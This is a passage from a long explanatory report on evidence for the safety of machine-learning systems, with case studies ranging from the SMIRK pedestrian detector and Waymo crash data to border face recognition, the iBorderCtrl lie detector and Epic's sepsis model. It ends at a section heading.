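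When SMIRK's radar detects an object that the car will hit within four seconds, a neural network looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. If it finds one, a second network checks whether the image resembles the training data. This out-of-distribution check is meant to stop the car from braking for something that only looks like a person. If the detection passes this check and a final one against simple physical rules, the car brakes.

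The claim covers only narrow operating conditions. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road with clear markings, in clear daylight, with the sun overhead and clean sensors. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h. The pedestrian is upright, so the claim does not cover someone who has fallen on the road.

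The team identified two hazards. The first is missing a pedestrian, which could be fatal, though the driver can still brake. The second is braking for no reason, which could also be fatal because a car behind might crash into this one, and the driver can do nothing about it. Six numerical requirements follow from these hazards, and the table gives four of them with the results on the verification data.

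| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With out-of-distribution check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians detected within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

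The other two requirements are that the component locate pedestrians to within 50 cm and process ten images a second. It met both easily. Its largest position error was 12.8 cm, and its longest processing time was about 52 milliseconds.

Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets every requirement, but it fails the one in the fourth row, which allows no more than 1% of sequences to contain more than one miss. The team tested against a 3% limit instead, and SMIRK passed with 2.3%.

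The limits are also weakly justified. The 93% comes from an illustrative example in the AMLAS guidance, the one whose wording the first section criticised. The team checked that SMIRK could feasibly meet it but did not calculate it from an acceptable number of deaths or injuries. None of the requirements includes a confidence level.

The data all come from the simulator. Eight virtual people walk or run through 616 scenarios each, which vary in speed, angle and distance, and five plain shapes, such as cones and cubes, cross the road in 20 scenarios each. The team used different characters in each data set. The developers trained the detector on a man in casual clothes, a man in business clothes and a woman in business casual, plus cylinders. Engineers who had not helped to develop the model then tested it on a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker, plus cubes and pyramids.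 This separates the data more strictly than shuffling the images would have. But the 208,884 verification images show only three people, so they amount to far fewer independent tests.

The out-of-distribution check compresses the part of the image around the detected object, reconstructs it, and rejects it if the reconstruction is poor. A network trained on pedestrians should reconstruct pedestrians well and cones badly. The check was unreliable at close range, so the team switched it off for objects less than 10 metres away.

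On the developers' own test data, the check reduced false detections within 80 metres from 444 to 13, while misses within 50 metres rose only from 173 to 193. On the verification data, it reduced false detections from 330 to 23, but misses within 50 metres rose from 165 to 2,927. About half of the original 330 false detections were pyramids. The rest were children whom the detector had found but outlined badly, and braking for them would have been correct.

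Of the 2,762 extra misses, all within 50 metres, 2,546 were images of the construction worker, 203 of the child and 13 of the businesswoman. Each character goes through the same scenarios, so about 29,000 of the close images should show the worker. The complete component misses him in roughly 9% of these, which is above the 7% limit. His work clothes may be the reason, because the check was trained only on images of people in casual or office clothes.

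Borg and colleagues report these counts, but they examine the requirements separately only for children, whom they call the most troublesome group. The system misses 0.81% of images of the child within 50 metres. They also note that it has difficulty with pedestrians who are only partly in view, and by their counts it misses 22% of those images.

Tests of the whole system were more reassuring. In 25 scenarios with a pedestrian, four of them with the construction worker, SMIRK always started braking at the first opportunity. It avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres away. In the 13 scenarios with a plain shape, it never braked. Repeating all 38 scenarios with small random changes gave the same outcomes. Yet even 25 successes in 25 independent trials would show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 11%.

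The team acknowledges several gaps in the case. It has not analysed how the case would carry over to a real vehicle. The simulator contains only what people add to it, so the detector has been exposed to very few things other than pedestrians. All pedestrians share one radar signature, and all shapes another, which may have affected the system tests. The case also leaves out deliberate attacks. It is still more useful than a confidential safety case with better results, because an outsider can find the construction worker in the published counts. The companies involved were so worried about liability that the team removed most records of who had contributed what, which may explain why so few cases like this one are published.

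### Obstacles in front of driverless trains

SMIRK has to find people, but a driverless train also has to stop for a tree or a boulder. *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) lists typical safety goals. The system has to recognise potentially dangerous objects in the space the train needs to pass through, and people in that space or close enough for the train's suction to reach them. It also has to avoid unjustified emergency braking.

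The goal for objects depends on where something is and whether it could do harm, so the claim also covers objects that belong to no class. This is the same approach as training the crossing camera to recognise only an empty crossing. The next step does require classes, however, because the train's response depends on the type of obstacle. An emergency stop for every plastic bag would violate the third goal, but a system that learns to ignore plastic bags may also ignore something heavier that looks like one.

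EU railway rules allow three ways to decide how reliable the system must be. Developers can follow an accepted code of practice, but none exists for safety-critical machine learning. They can compare the train with a similar system, but driverless metros run on protected tracks. They can also estimate the risk explicitly, as the German project safe.trAIn did. It arrived at a limit of 1% on the probability that the system fails each time it has to act. Under the zero-failure formula, the system must detect 299 independent obstructions without a miss to support that limit.

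How the system compares with a human driver depends heavily on what one measures. The simple assumption that drivers make one error per thousand hours leads to a demanding target. But Thomas and Conrad cite a study in which drivers could prevent only 30% of collisions even in good visibility, because they have little chance of seeing an obstacle and reacting in time. An automatic system could therefore prevent many more collisions than drivers do and still fail to meet the 1% target for detection. It could also detect 99% of obstacles but prevent few collisions, if it detected most of them too late to stop.

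Thomas and Conrad believe that a single trained component can justify only a low level of integrity, and that the rest of the architecture has to make up the difference to reach the target. They suggest pairing the network with conventional software, running dissimilar networks in parallel, checking for unfamiliar inputs in service, and comparing the results with maps and position data. The pairing with conventional software seems the most useful for unlisted objects, because software that measures whether anything stands above the rails needs no list of obstacles. As with the crossing's camera and radar, the developers would have to show that the network and the software rarely fail together.

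For the network itself, they recommend dividing the operating conditions into many small "micro" domains and testing each. This makes gaps in the data easier to find but multiplies the number of tests, as separate claims for day and night do at the crossing.

### Landing aids and generalisation bounds

Aviation has the strictest targets and, so far, the least settled rules for machine learning. The European regulator, EASA, published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in 2024 and its first formal proposal on trustworthy AI in November 2025. An industry standard, ED-324, was due at the end of 2024 but had not appeared when Thomas and Conrad wrote their paper.

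In its concept paper, EASA asks applicants for "generalisation bounds", mathematical limits on how much worse a model can perform on new inputs than on the data used to develop it. EASA had explored the idea with Daedalean, a Swiss company, in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (2020). Their example was a landing aid in which a neural network finds the runway in camera images so that the system can calculate the aircraft's position for the approach.

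A classical bound of this kind uses only the training data. With probability 1 − δ,

true error rate ≤ training error rate + √[(8/*n*)(*d* ln(2e*n*/*d*) + ln(4/δ))]

Here *n* is the number of independent training images, e is about 2.718, and *d* is the model's capacity, the largest number of images for which it could learn every possible labelling. The formula holds when *n* is at least as large as *d*. A model with high capacity can memorise its training data, so good results on those data are weak evidence that it will perform well on new images.

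The bound is useless for a modern network. SMIRK's detector has about 7.5 million adjustable numbers, which is small by current standards. If its capacity is also 7.5 million, limiting the gap to one percentage point would take about nine trillion independent images. The developers trained it on about a hundred thousand images, far fewer than 7.5 million, so the formula doesn't apply. The detector may still generalise well, but this formula can't show it.

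Testing the finished network on new images gives a much better bound, which doesn't depend on the network's size:

true error rate ≤ test error rate + √[ln(1/δ)/(2*n*)]

With 10,000 independent images and 95% confidence, the margin is about 1.2 percentage points. If the network makes no errors on them, the rule of three gives a tighter limit of 0.03%. In practice, the most useful generalisation bound is the ordinary confidence bound on a separate test set.

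An upper bound on the error rate also depends on independent tests, and images from one landing are nearly identical. Suppose a network finds the runway in every image from 100 approaches, each with 1,000 images. Treating each image as a test gives an upper bound of 0.003% on the error rate, but treating each approach as a test gives 3%. If the approaches were all to the same five airports and the claim covers airports in general, five successes show only that the network fails at fewer than 45% of airports. None of these figures is close to the aircraft target of one failure in a billion hours. The pilot or another instrument has to catch most of the network's errors, and the safety case needs evidence that they can.

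### What a fleet's crash record can show

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several American cities, has one of the best driving records to examine. In 2025 its researchers, led by Kristofer Kusano, published a peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. It covers 56.7 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, up to January 2025. The rate of crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse was 85% below the human benchmark (95% confidence interval: 39% to 99%). The rate of crashes that injured pedestrians was 92% lower.

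The first interval is wide because such crashes are rare, but all of it favours Waymo. The record can't yet support a claim about deaths, because at the rate used in the RAND calculation, human drivers would have had fewer than one fatal accident over the same distance.

The fairness of the comparison depends mostly on the benchmark, which comes from police records in the same areas. People don't report every crash to the police, but Waymo has to report even minor ones to the federal regulator, so an uncorrected comparison would make Waymo look worse than it is. Other differences favour Waymo, which decides where and in what weather its cars drive and maintains them better than many private owners do. The researchers adjusted for location, but no adjustment can remove every difference. The human average also includes drunk drivers, so beating it does not establish that the cars match a competent,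 careful driver. Waymo employees wrote the study, although the crash reports are public. Moderate errors in the benchmark would not reverse an 85% reduction, but they could change its size considerably.

For a safety case, the record is direct evidence about the whole system in the places where it drove, but poor evidence about any one component. Suppose a car hits a pedestrian once in ten million encounters. Its camera might miss 1 pedestrian in 100, with the other sensors missing 1 in 1,000 of those and a late manoeuvre preventing 99% of the remaining collisions. Or the camera might miss 1 in 10 and the other sensors 1 in 10,000 of those, with the same late manoeuvre. Both designs have the same crash rate, though the second camera misses ten times as many pedestrians. A buyer could not tell from the crash rate that the second camera would be more dangerous in a car without those other sensors.

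A crash also doesn't reveal which part failed. Another driver may have caused it, or the software may have detected an object but predicted its path wrongly, as in Tempe. Software with a low average crash rate can still have a specific fault that rarely causes a crash, as with Waymo's handling of stopped school buses, which later led the company to recall its software. To learn a component's error rate, engineers have to compare its output with what the recordings show was really there, including on uneventful journeys.

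Some newer driving models have no separate perception component to measure. Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues study models that take in camera images and a passenger's spoken or written instructions and directly produce driving actions (*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, 2026). A safety case for these models needs claims about two new errors, obeying a dangerous instruction and refusing a safe one. If passengers seldom gave dangerous instructions, a fleet's crash record would be weak evidence about how often the model obeys them, so testers would have to give such instructions deliberately, in a simulator or on a closed track.

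## What evidence do border systems offer?

Border authorities seldom publish a document called a safety case, so readers have to assemble the argument from published accuracy requirements, test reports and official assurances. These documents can usually support a claim about how frequently software fails to recognise an honest traveller, and can often support one about how frequently it confuses two strangers picked at random. They provide much less evidence about how many impostors get through. The published evidence is weaker still for software that judges a traveller's honesty or age.

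### Choosing a threshold

An automatic gate makes a one-to-one check. Software compares a live picture of the traveller with the photograph in the passport chip and calculates a similarity score. The gate opens if the score reaches a threshold, which the operator chooses. Raising the threshold stops more impostors but also turns away more honest travellers.

Suppose 10,000 honest travellers and 10 people with somebody else's passport use a group of gates each day. All the figures are invented.

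| Threshold | False match rate | False non-match rate | Honest travellers stopped per day | Impostors admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1% | 0.5% | 50 | one in 10 days |
| Medium | 0.1% | 2% | 200 | one in 100 days |
| High | 0.01% | 6% | 600 | one in 1,000 days |

The supplier could truthfully advertise a false non-match rate of 0.5% and a false match rate of 0.01%, but no single threshold gives both. A claim about either error rate must therefore include the other rate at the same threshold.

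### Searching a gallery

In a one-to-many search, software compares one face with every photograph in a stored collection, called a gallery. It could be a list of wanted people or of the passengers booked on a flight. Every comparison is another chance of a false match. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, a talk by the scientist who leads face recognition testing at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the usual formula for someone who is not in the gallery:

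chance of a false alarm = 1 − (1 − *f*)ᴺ ≈ *N* × *f*

Here *f* is the false match rate for one comparison and *N* is the number of people in the gallery. The approximation holds when *N* × *f* is small.

At the medium threshold in the table, *f* is 0.1%. If the police used that threshold to search a list of 1,000 wanted people, the software would raise a false alarm for 63% of innocent travellers. To limit false alarms to 1 traveller in 1,000, they would need a higher threshold, with a false match rate of about 1 in a million, and the software would then miss more of the people they want.

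Grother gives the example of a casino that compares each of its 10,000 daily visitors with a list of 500 known cheats. A false match rate of 1 in a million per comparison would produce five false alarms a day. If one listed cheat came each week, staff would deal with about 35 false alarms for every correct one. Grother adds that some algorithms keep the false alarm rate roughly constant as the list grows, so a tester should measure this rate rather than calculate it this way.

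### Three kinds of test

The ISO/IEC 19795 standard distinguishes three ways to test biometric systems. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 7*, a NIST study of airport boarding, Grother, Hom and colleagues (2021) explain how these tests are used at borders.

| Type of test | What testers do | What it can show | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | Run software on stored images | Both error rates at any threshold, on very many people | No cameras, queues or tired travellers |
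| Scenario | Have volunteers use a copy of the system in a laboratory | How people, camera and software work together | Few people, and an imitation of the real place |
| Operational | Observe the real system with its real users | Delays, failed captures and how often staff have to help | Testers may not know who the travellers really are, and watching can change behaviour |

An airline should ask for an operational test if it wants to know how many passengers will need help from staff. Operational tests are poorly suited to measuring false matches, because a successful impostor is logged like any other traveller. A technology test can measure false matches, since the testers know which images show the same person, but it can't reveal problems at a particular gate, such as a camera facing a sunny window.

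Technology tests also produce large numbers of comparisons, but these are not independent, because each person appears in many of them. Comparing each of 3,000 people with all the others gives about 4.5 million comparisons. If they were independent, a test with no false matches would support an upper limit of about 0.67 in a million on the false match rate, by the rule of three. But 3,000 people form only 1,500 pairs in which nobody appears twice, and 1,500 independent comparisons would support a limit of only 0.2%. The right limit lies between the two, depending on how much false matches cluster around particular people.

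A single face can have a large effect on the measured false match rate. Suppose that one of the 3,000 people has a blurred photograph that matches 1% of the others, and that everyone else produces three false matches in total. The test then produces about 33 false matches, or 7 per million comparisons. Without that person there are three, or 0.7 per million. Another group of 3,000 might contain no such photograph, or three of them. Testers can allow for this by calculating how the result varies when they leave out or resample people rather than individual comparisons.

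### The Frontex guidelines for automatic gates

The *Best Practice Technical Guidelines for Automated Border Control (ABC) Systems* (2015) from Frontex, the EU's border agency, set error limits for gates that compare faces. The false match rate had to be 0.1% or less, and at that setting the false non-match rate was not supposed to exceed 5%. In the invented table, only the medium threshold meets both limits. Frontex also recommended that an independent laboratory or official agency measure both rates, and told operators not to rely on the supplier's figures alone.

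Frontex proposed a way to monitor false matches in service despite the shortage of known impostors. The system keeps the passport photographs of the last ten travellers for a short time and compares each new traveller's live face with them. Each pair should show two different people, so any match is false. Frontex recommended at least 30,000 such comparisons, which at a rate of 0.1% gives about 30 errors, the number required by the rule of 30. But the comparisons would come from only about 3,000 travellers, so they would not be fully independent.

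The method measures the error rate for what Frontex calls "passive" impostors, people who present a passport without trying to resemble its owner. A real impostor would pick the passport of somebody who looks similar, and might also use a disguise or a manipulated photograph. The ten previous travellers may include relatives from the same flight, which would raise the measured rate.

A larger problem comes from how some gates choose an image. *Border control*, a paper by Despiegel, Gentric and Fondeur from the gate manufacturer Morpho, describes gates that compare one video frame after another with the passport photograph and open as soon as any frame scores high enough. The log then holds the frame in which the traveller looked most like his own passport photograph. An impostor would get dozens of chances to look like the photograph in a stolen passport, and a check that uses only the logged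 frame does not account for those chances.

The Morpho team recorded 180 people for ten seconds each, at five frames a second, and compared them with 4,800 passport-style photographs. They set the threshold so that the logged images gave a false match rate of 0.5%. With the full videos, the rate for four algorithms was between 6.9% and 7.4%, about 14 times as high. Fifty independent frames with a 0.5% chance each would have given 22%, so the frames were strongly correlated. If the same factor applied to a gate that had barely passed Frontex's check on logged images, its real false match rate would be about 1.4%.

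Despiegel and colleagues recommend choosing the frame by its picture quality, without reference to the passport. The gate would then log the same image whether the traveller was honest or an impostor, so an auditor could calculate the true rate from the log. At the same real false match rate of 0.5%, this method turned away 4.4% of honest travellers instead of 7.6%, although the average crossing took 7 seconds instead of 5.2. Those percentages are about 8 and 14 of the 180 volunteers, and a manufacturer has an interest in the outcome. The argument about logged images is more convincing than the comparison because it follows from how the gates work.

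An alternative is to send people through with the wrong passports and count how many get in. By the rule of 30, measuring an error rate of 0.5% takes about 6,000 independent attempts. Despiegel and colleagues consider a test with several thousand people far too expensive.

### NIST's simulated flights

The United States began a trial in late 2018 in which a camera at the departure gate replaces the boarding pass. The software searches for each passenger's face among photographs of the people booked on the flight. A match lets the passenger board and records a visa holder's departure from the country. The authorities justify the system partly by comparing it with paper boarding passes. A stowaway can steal a boarding pass, and someone who wants to fake a departure only needs a friend to present one.

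Grother and colleagues tested the matching software offline. They built 567 galleries, each representing a flight of 420 people, from photographs taken when travellers entered the country. They then searched these galleries with photographs taken as people left. They set the threshold so that 1 in 3,333 people who were not on the flight's list would match somebody who was. By the formula for searches, this corresponds to a false match rate of about 1 in 1.4 million per comparison. The table gives, for five of the algorithms, the share of travellers each failed to match.

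| Algorithm and date | 420 people, all available photographs | 420 people, one photograph each | 42,000 people, one photograph each |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisionLabs-010, February 2021 | 0.02% | 0.13% | 0.61% |
| CloudWalk-HR-000, February 2021 | 0.03% | 0.18% | 0.43% |
| Microsoft-006, October 2018 | 0.23% | 0.71% | 3.21% |
| NEC-003, October 2018 | 0.99% | 1.29% | 1.78% |
| NEC-000, June 2018 | 15.41% | 18.85% | 91.97% |

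The largest gallery represents a security checkpoint for a whole airport. Keeping the false alarm rate at 1 in 3,333 there requires a false match rate per comparison that is a hundred times lower, yet the best algorithms' misses rose only about two- to fivefold. The choice of algorithm mattered more. NEC supplied the matching software for the American system, and two versions it submitted four months apart differ by a factor of nearly 15 in the middle column.

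The best algorithm missed no passengers on 428 of the 567 flights, using one photograph per person. If misses had been independent, a rate of 0.13% would have left only about 328 flights without one. The misses must therefore have clustered on certain flights. One possible reason is that NIST filled each flight with people whose travel documents came from the same region. Another is that the 567 flights had about 238,000 seats but NIST had suitable photographs of only about 122,000 travellers, so the same hard-to-match person could be on more than one flight.

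Since 2007, American law has required the authorities to verify the departure of 97% of travellers, and nearly all the algorithms in the study were accurate enough for that. But a passenger can also fail to match because the government has no earlier photograph, because a name on the airline's list is wrong, or because the camera does not take a picture. During visits to five airports in 2019, Grother saw cameras that took a picture only after the passenger had stepped away and come back. The software's error rate of 0.13% is therefore a poor estimate of how many passengers will need help. Grother and colleagues also warn that they can't be sure how well their images represent those of the real system.

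The number of false matches in practice is even harder to estimate. Grother and colleagues say that the chosen rate implies one mismatch in about eight flights (3,333 divided by 420). That seems too high, because the rate applies only to people who are not booked on the flight, and few of them are in the queue. But in 2019 the cameras sometimes caught airline staff near the gate and matched them to passengers. A booked passenger can also match another passenger's photograph, and the error may come to light later, when the second person seems to board twice.

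Deliberate fraud does not show up in this way. Suppose someone wants to overstay a visa and sends a friend to the airport in their place. The software will probably reject the friend, but staff who are used to helping rejected passengers may check the papers by eye and let the friend board. The system's real false match rate then depends more on the staff than on the algorithm.

### Who is matched by mistake?

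Face recognition has improved greatly. Grother (2024) reports in *Face Recognition* that software from one American developer, Rank One Computing, failed to recognise 28% of people in 2017 and less than 0.2% in 2024, with the false match rate fixed at 1 in a million. By 2026, according to Grother, most of the remaining misses involved very poor images, injuries, children or photographs many years old. He considers software far better than people at comparing strangers' faces, especially when the people are tired or under time pressure, as border officers often are.

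False match rates differ between demographic groups. One of Grother's charts shows results for a recent algorithm using a single worldwide threshold, set for a nominal false match rate of 1 in 33,000. For pairs of men aged 20 to 35, the actual rate was about 1 in 24,000 in one Eastern European group, but about 1 in 1,600 in one South-East Asian group and 1 in 1,550 in one West African group. NIST has also found that most algorithms have higher false match rates for women, the very young and the old. The differences vary between algorithms, and some Chinese algorithms have low false match rates on Chinese faces.

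In a search, the chance of a false alarm also depends on the make-up of the gallery. Grother imagines a gallery with 20,000 people from group A and 80,000 from group B. False matches occur only within a group, at a rate of 1 in 100,000 for A and 1 in 10 million for B. An innocent person from group A then has about a 20% chance (20,000/100,000) of causing a false alarm, compared with 0.8% for one from group B. If the police search for 1,000 innocent people from each group, they get about 208 false alarms, 200 of them for people from group A.

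Real algorithms can show gaps of this size. Grother reports a search test with a target of 1 false alarm in 500 searches. The worst rate he highlights was 1 in 16, for East Asian women, while the rate for Eastern European men was about 1 in 1,300. The remedies are to choose an algorithm with small differences between groups or to raise the threshold until the worst-affected group meets the limit. A higher threshold reduces accuracy somewhat for everyone, but only slightly with the best algorithms. The 2021 boarding study found that differences in *missed* matches between men and women were small or absent in the most accurate algorithms.

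About 0.7% of Americans have an identical twin, and in 2024 Grother listed twins among the unsolved problems. Tests that pair people at random almost never pair twins, so a false match rate of 1 in a million from such a test does not apply to a man who travels on his identical twin's passport. Grother thinks a person may do better than software if the pictures are good, because a person can look for a small mark that only one twin has. A safety case could exclude twins from the claim and leave them to an officer, but the officer would first have to know that the traveller is a twin.

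### The EU Entry/Exit System

The EU has since set binding limits for a much larger system than the gates in the Frontex guidelines. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/2226* (2017), the Entry/Exit System records when people from outside the EU cross its external borders and when officers refuse them entry. It began operating in October 2025. For the authorities, its main advantages over passport stamps are that it can find people who overstay or return under another name.

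The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/329* (2019) sets accuracy requirements for the EU's Entry/Exit System and rules for monitoring them. According to Biometric Update's *EU sets biometric standards for entry exit system*, a fingerprint search may miss at most 1.5% of people already in the database, and a search using both fingerprints and face may miss at most 1%. Both limits apply at a false alarm rate of 0.1%. eu-LISA, the EU agency that runs the system, must measure performance at least once a month.

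Suppose officers register a million apparently new visitors, of whom 100 are already in the database under another name. A system that just meets the limits for face and fingerprints finds 99 of the 100 and raises about 1,000 false alarms. Officers therefore have to clear about ten innocent people for each person they catch. That may be acceptable, but it depends on officers having time to examine each alarm properly.

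The database also keeps growing. With 100 million people in it, a false alarm rate of 0.1% per search corresponds to a false match rate of 1 in 100 billion per comparison. No test could include enough independent pairs of people to establish that rate. Testers can measure whole searches instead, and 2,995 independent searches without a false alarm would support the 0.1% limit with 95% confidence. They would have to repeat the test as the database grew.

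All these figures are requirements. To support an error-rate claim, a safety case would need eu-LISA's monthly measurements since the launch, with the number of searches behind each one and separate results by age, sex and region. It would also have to explain how it establishes whether two images show the same person. A returning visitor with the same passport provides a reliable pair of images for measuring misses, but a person who successfully registers under a second name leaves no sign of the error.

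### A lie detector for travellers

Claims about recognising faces at least concern a question with a definite answer, but iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded research project that ran from 2016 to 2019, tried to detect lies. Travellers would answer an animated border guard's questions over a webcam before their journey, and software would look for signs of deception in small movements of the face. The project ran pilots in Hungary, Greece and Latvia.

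The developers' published evidence, from 2018, came from about 30 volunteers. Some told the truth about what they had packed in a suitcase and others played the part of a liar. The software was right about 75% of the time on volunteers whose recordings the developers had not used to train it. Each video provides thousands of short samples, so excluding these recordings from training avoided testing the software on near-duplicates of its training samples.

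Even 24 correct verdicts on 32 independent people would be compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 57% to 89%. The volunteers were mostly men and mostly white Europeans, and they had little to lose if the software caught them. A frightened traveller who is telling the truth may behave differently.

Even if the software were right about 75% of liars and 75% of honest people, and 1 traveller in 1,000 lied, it would flag 75 liars and 24,975 honest people out of every 100,000 travellers. The project's defenders pointed out that it was research with volunteers, that the lie detector was only one of several checks, and that a human guard would make the decision. Those are good reasons for running an experiment, but they do not make the score informative, because more than 99% of the travellers flagged to the guard would still be honest.

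Patrick Breyer, then a German member of the European Parliament, sued the EU's research agency for the project's documents, including its ethical and legal assessments. The EU's General Court gave him partial access in December 2021, and the Court of Justice dismissed his appeal for more in September 2023. The case was about the public's right to see the documents, so neither court decided whether the detector worked. The documents still withheld make it harder for outsiders to reconstruct the safety argument.

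### Estimating an asylum seeker's age

Facial age estimation has much better evidence behind it, but the British government wants to use it where it is weakest. Many young asylum seekers arrive without papers, so officials have to decide whether to treat them as children. In July 2025 the government said software could become part of these assessments during 2026 if further tests went well. Ministers called it the most cost-effective option. Officers currently make a first judgement from appearance and behaviour, and have sometimes placed children in accommodation with adults. Software that did better than the officers could protect children even if it often made mistakes.

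In 2024 NIST evaluated six age-estimation algorithms, and the best had an average error of about three years on visa photographs. If the errors follow a bell curve around the true age, the software would judge about 40% of people who have just turned 17 to be 18 or over. With an average error of two years, it would still judge about a third of them to be 18 or over.

As with face matching, officials could move the threshold. If they treated someone as an adult only when the estimate was above 23, about 5% of people who have just turned 17 would wrongly pass as adults. But only about 20% of 20-year-olds would pass, and the rest would need another assessment. The software would help with clear cases, such as a 35-year-old man who claims to be 16, but would be of little use in the disputes near 18 that cause most of the difficulty.

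Visa photographs also differ from the conditions of use. Refugee charities object that hunger, trauma and a hard journey can make a child look older, which would make the software more likely to mistake a child for an adult, the more dangerous error. Testing this requires asylum seekers whose dates of birth are certain, which excludes anyone whose age is in dispute. The German dialect software has the same gap, because its errors matter most for applicants whose origin nobody can confirm. A fair trial of the age-estimation software would compare it with the officers on young people from the same countries who have reliable papers, and report how often each treats a child as an adult.

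## Which conditions in service make a measured rate wrong?

A rate measured in a test can be wrong in service because of distribution shift, a difference between the two in the inputs or their correct labels. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, define it as

P(X, Y | source) ≠ P(X, Y | target)

where X is the input, Y is the correct label, and P(X, Y) is how often the two occur together. Their source is the training data, but the definition works equally well with the test as the source and daily use as the target.

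A measured error rate can mislead if the inputs in service look different from those in the test, if people apply the label differently, or if one label has become rarer. It can also mislead if somebody chooses the inputs on purpose or if staff respond badly to the output.

### Poor photographs in Thai clinics

Google researchers developed software that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) compared the software with human graders on 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme. All the images were gradable, meaning clear enough for a diagnosis. A clinic can't leave out the unclear ones. Nurses photograph patients in whatever room they have, and some of the pictures are dark or blurred.

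Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed the software in use at eleven Thai clinics and interviewed the nurses for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*. They describe social and environmental factors that affected the model's performance and the nurses' work. A study of this kind can't show how much each factor changes the error rate.

Software can reject poor images instead of guessing, but the clinic must still decide what to do with those patients. Suppose 80 of 1,000 patients have the disease, and the software has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% on clear images. If every image is clear, the software misses 8 sick patients and the clinic refers 118 people to a specialist. If the software instead rejects one image in five, whether or not the patient is sick, and the clinic refers all those patients too, referrals rise to about 294.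 About 6 sick patients then go undetected if everyone attends. If half of the patients with rejected images never reach the specialist, that number rises to about 14, even though the software's sensitivity on clear images is still 90%.

Later field results were encouraging. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports a prospective study of 7,651 patients in the Thai programme between December 2018 and March 2020. The software gave results immediately, and the clinics referred 31.5% of the patients, some for eye disease and others for unclear images or poor eyesight. The software was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening disease, but a safety case would need separate rates for misses and false alarms. Retina specialists also checked every image as a precaution, so a clinic without this check could not assume that its patients were equally safe.

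### A sepsis model in other hospitals

Epic, an American supplier of electronic health records, sells a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Epic built the first version from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Hundreds of hospitals then used the model on their own patients.

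In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked Epic's model against the records of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan, who had 38,455 hospital stays between them. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. The main measure was the AUROC, which here shows how well the model distinguishes patients who develop sepsis from those who don't, with 0.5 equivalent to guessing. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan study found 0.63. At the usual alarm thresholds, the model detected 33% of cases among admitted patients, and 12% of its alarms were correct, according to *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, a later study in Houston.

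Much of the gap may come from how each side defined sepsis. Epic used billing codes, while the Michigan team used clinical signs and their timing. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the team said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but that billing codes were too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. A code on the final bill does not show whether an alarm came before or after the doctors had noticed the illness. The model also used antibiotics as an input. Doctors who order antibiotics often suspect an infection already, so a model can score well by detecting what doctors already suspect instead of warning them.

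*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies, with a total cohort of 922,754, and found an average AUROC of 0.65, so Michigan's poor result was not just bad luck. The heterogeneity was 99.7%, so nearly all the variation between the results reflected real differences rather than chance. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports individual results ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The average is therefore a poor predictor of performance at another hospital.

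Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. For each system, they chose the alarm threshold that gave a sensitivity of 60%.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
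|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold score for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Share of flagged encounters that had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of a blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site, but the third row shows why it is hard to make a single claim for all of them. If Michigan raised its threshold to Emory's 37, it would detect fewer than 60% of its cases, because a higher threshold misses more cases. Strictly speaking, these are four different models, since each site had adjusted its own. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at recognising sepsis that patients arrive with than sepsis that begins in hospital. At Emory,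 71.5% of the cases began in the emergency department, compared with 38.9% at Michigan.

The last row of the table also matters for sensitivity. The model gives no reliable score in the first hour unless a standard blood count result is available, so the investigators excluded patients who met the definition of sepsis before then. If these patients count as missed, sensitivity falls from 60% to 42% at Michigan and 54% at Emory.

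Clinical practice can even change which answers count as correct. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered a culture (a laboratory test for infection) and given antibiotics. An alarm can prompt a doctor to do both, which makes the alarm look correct. The investigators think this effect was small, because recorded sepsis did not become more common after the new model came into use. But if a patient had sepsis that the doctors did not suspect and the model did not flag, that patient does not appear in the data as a miss.

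### What an alarm means when the disease is rare

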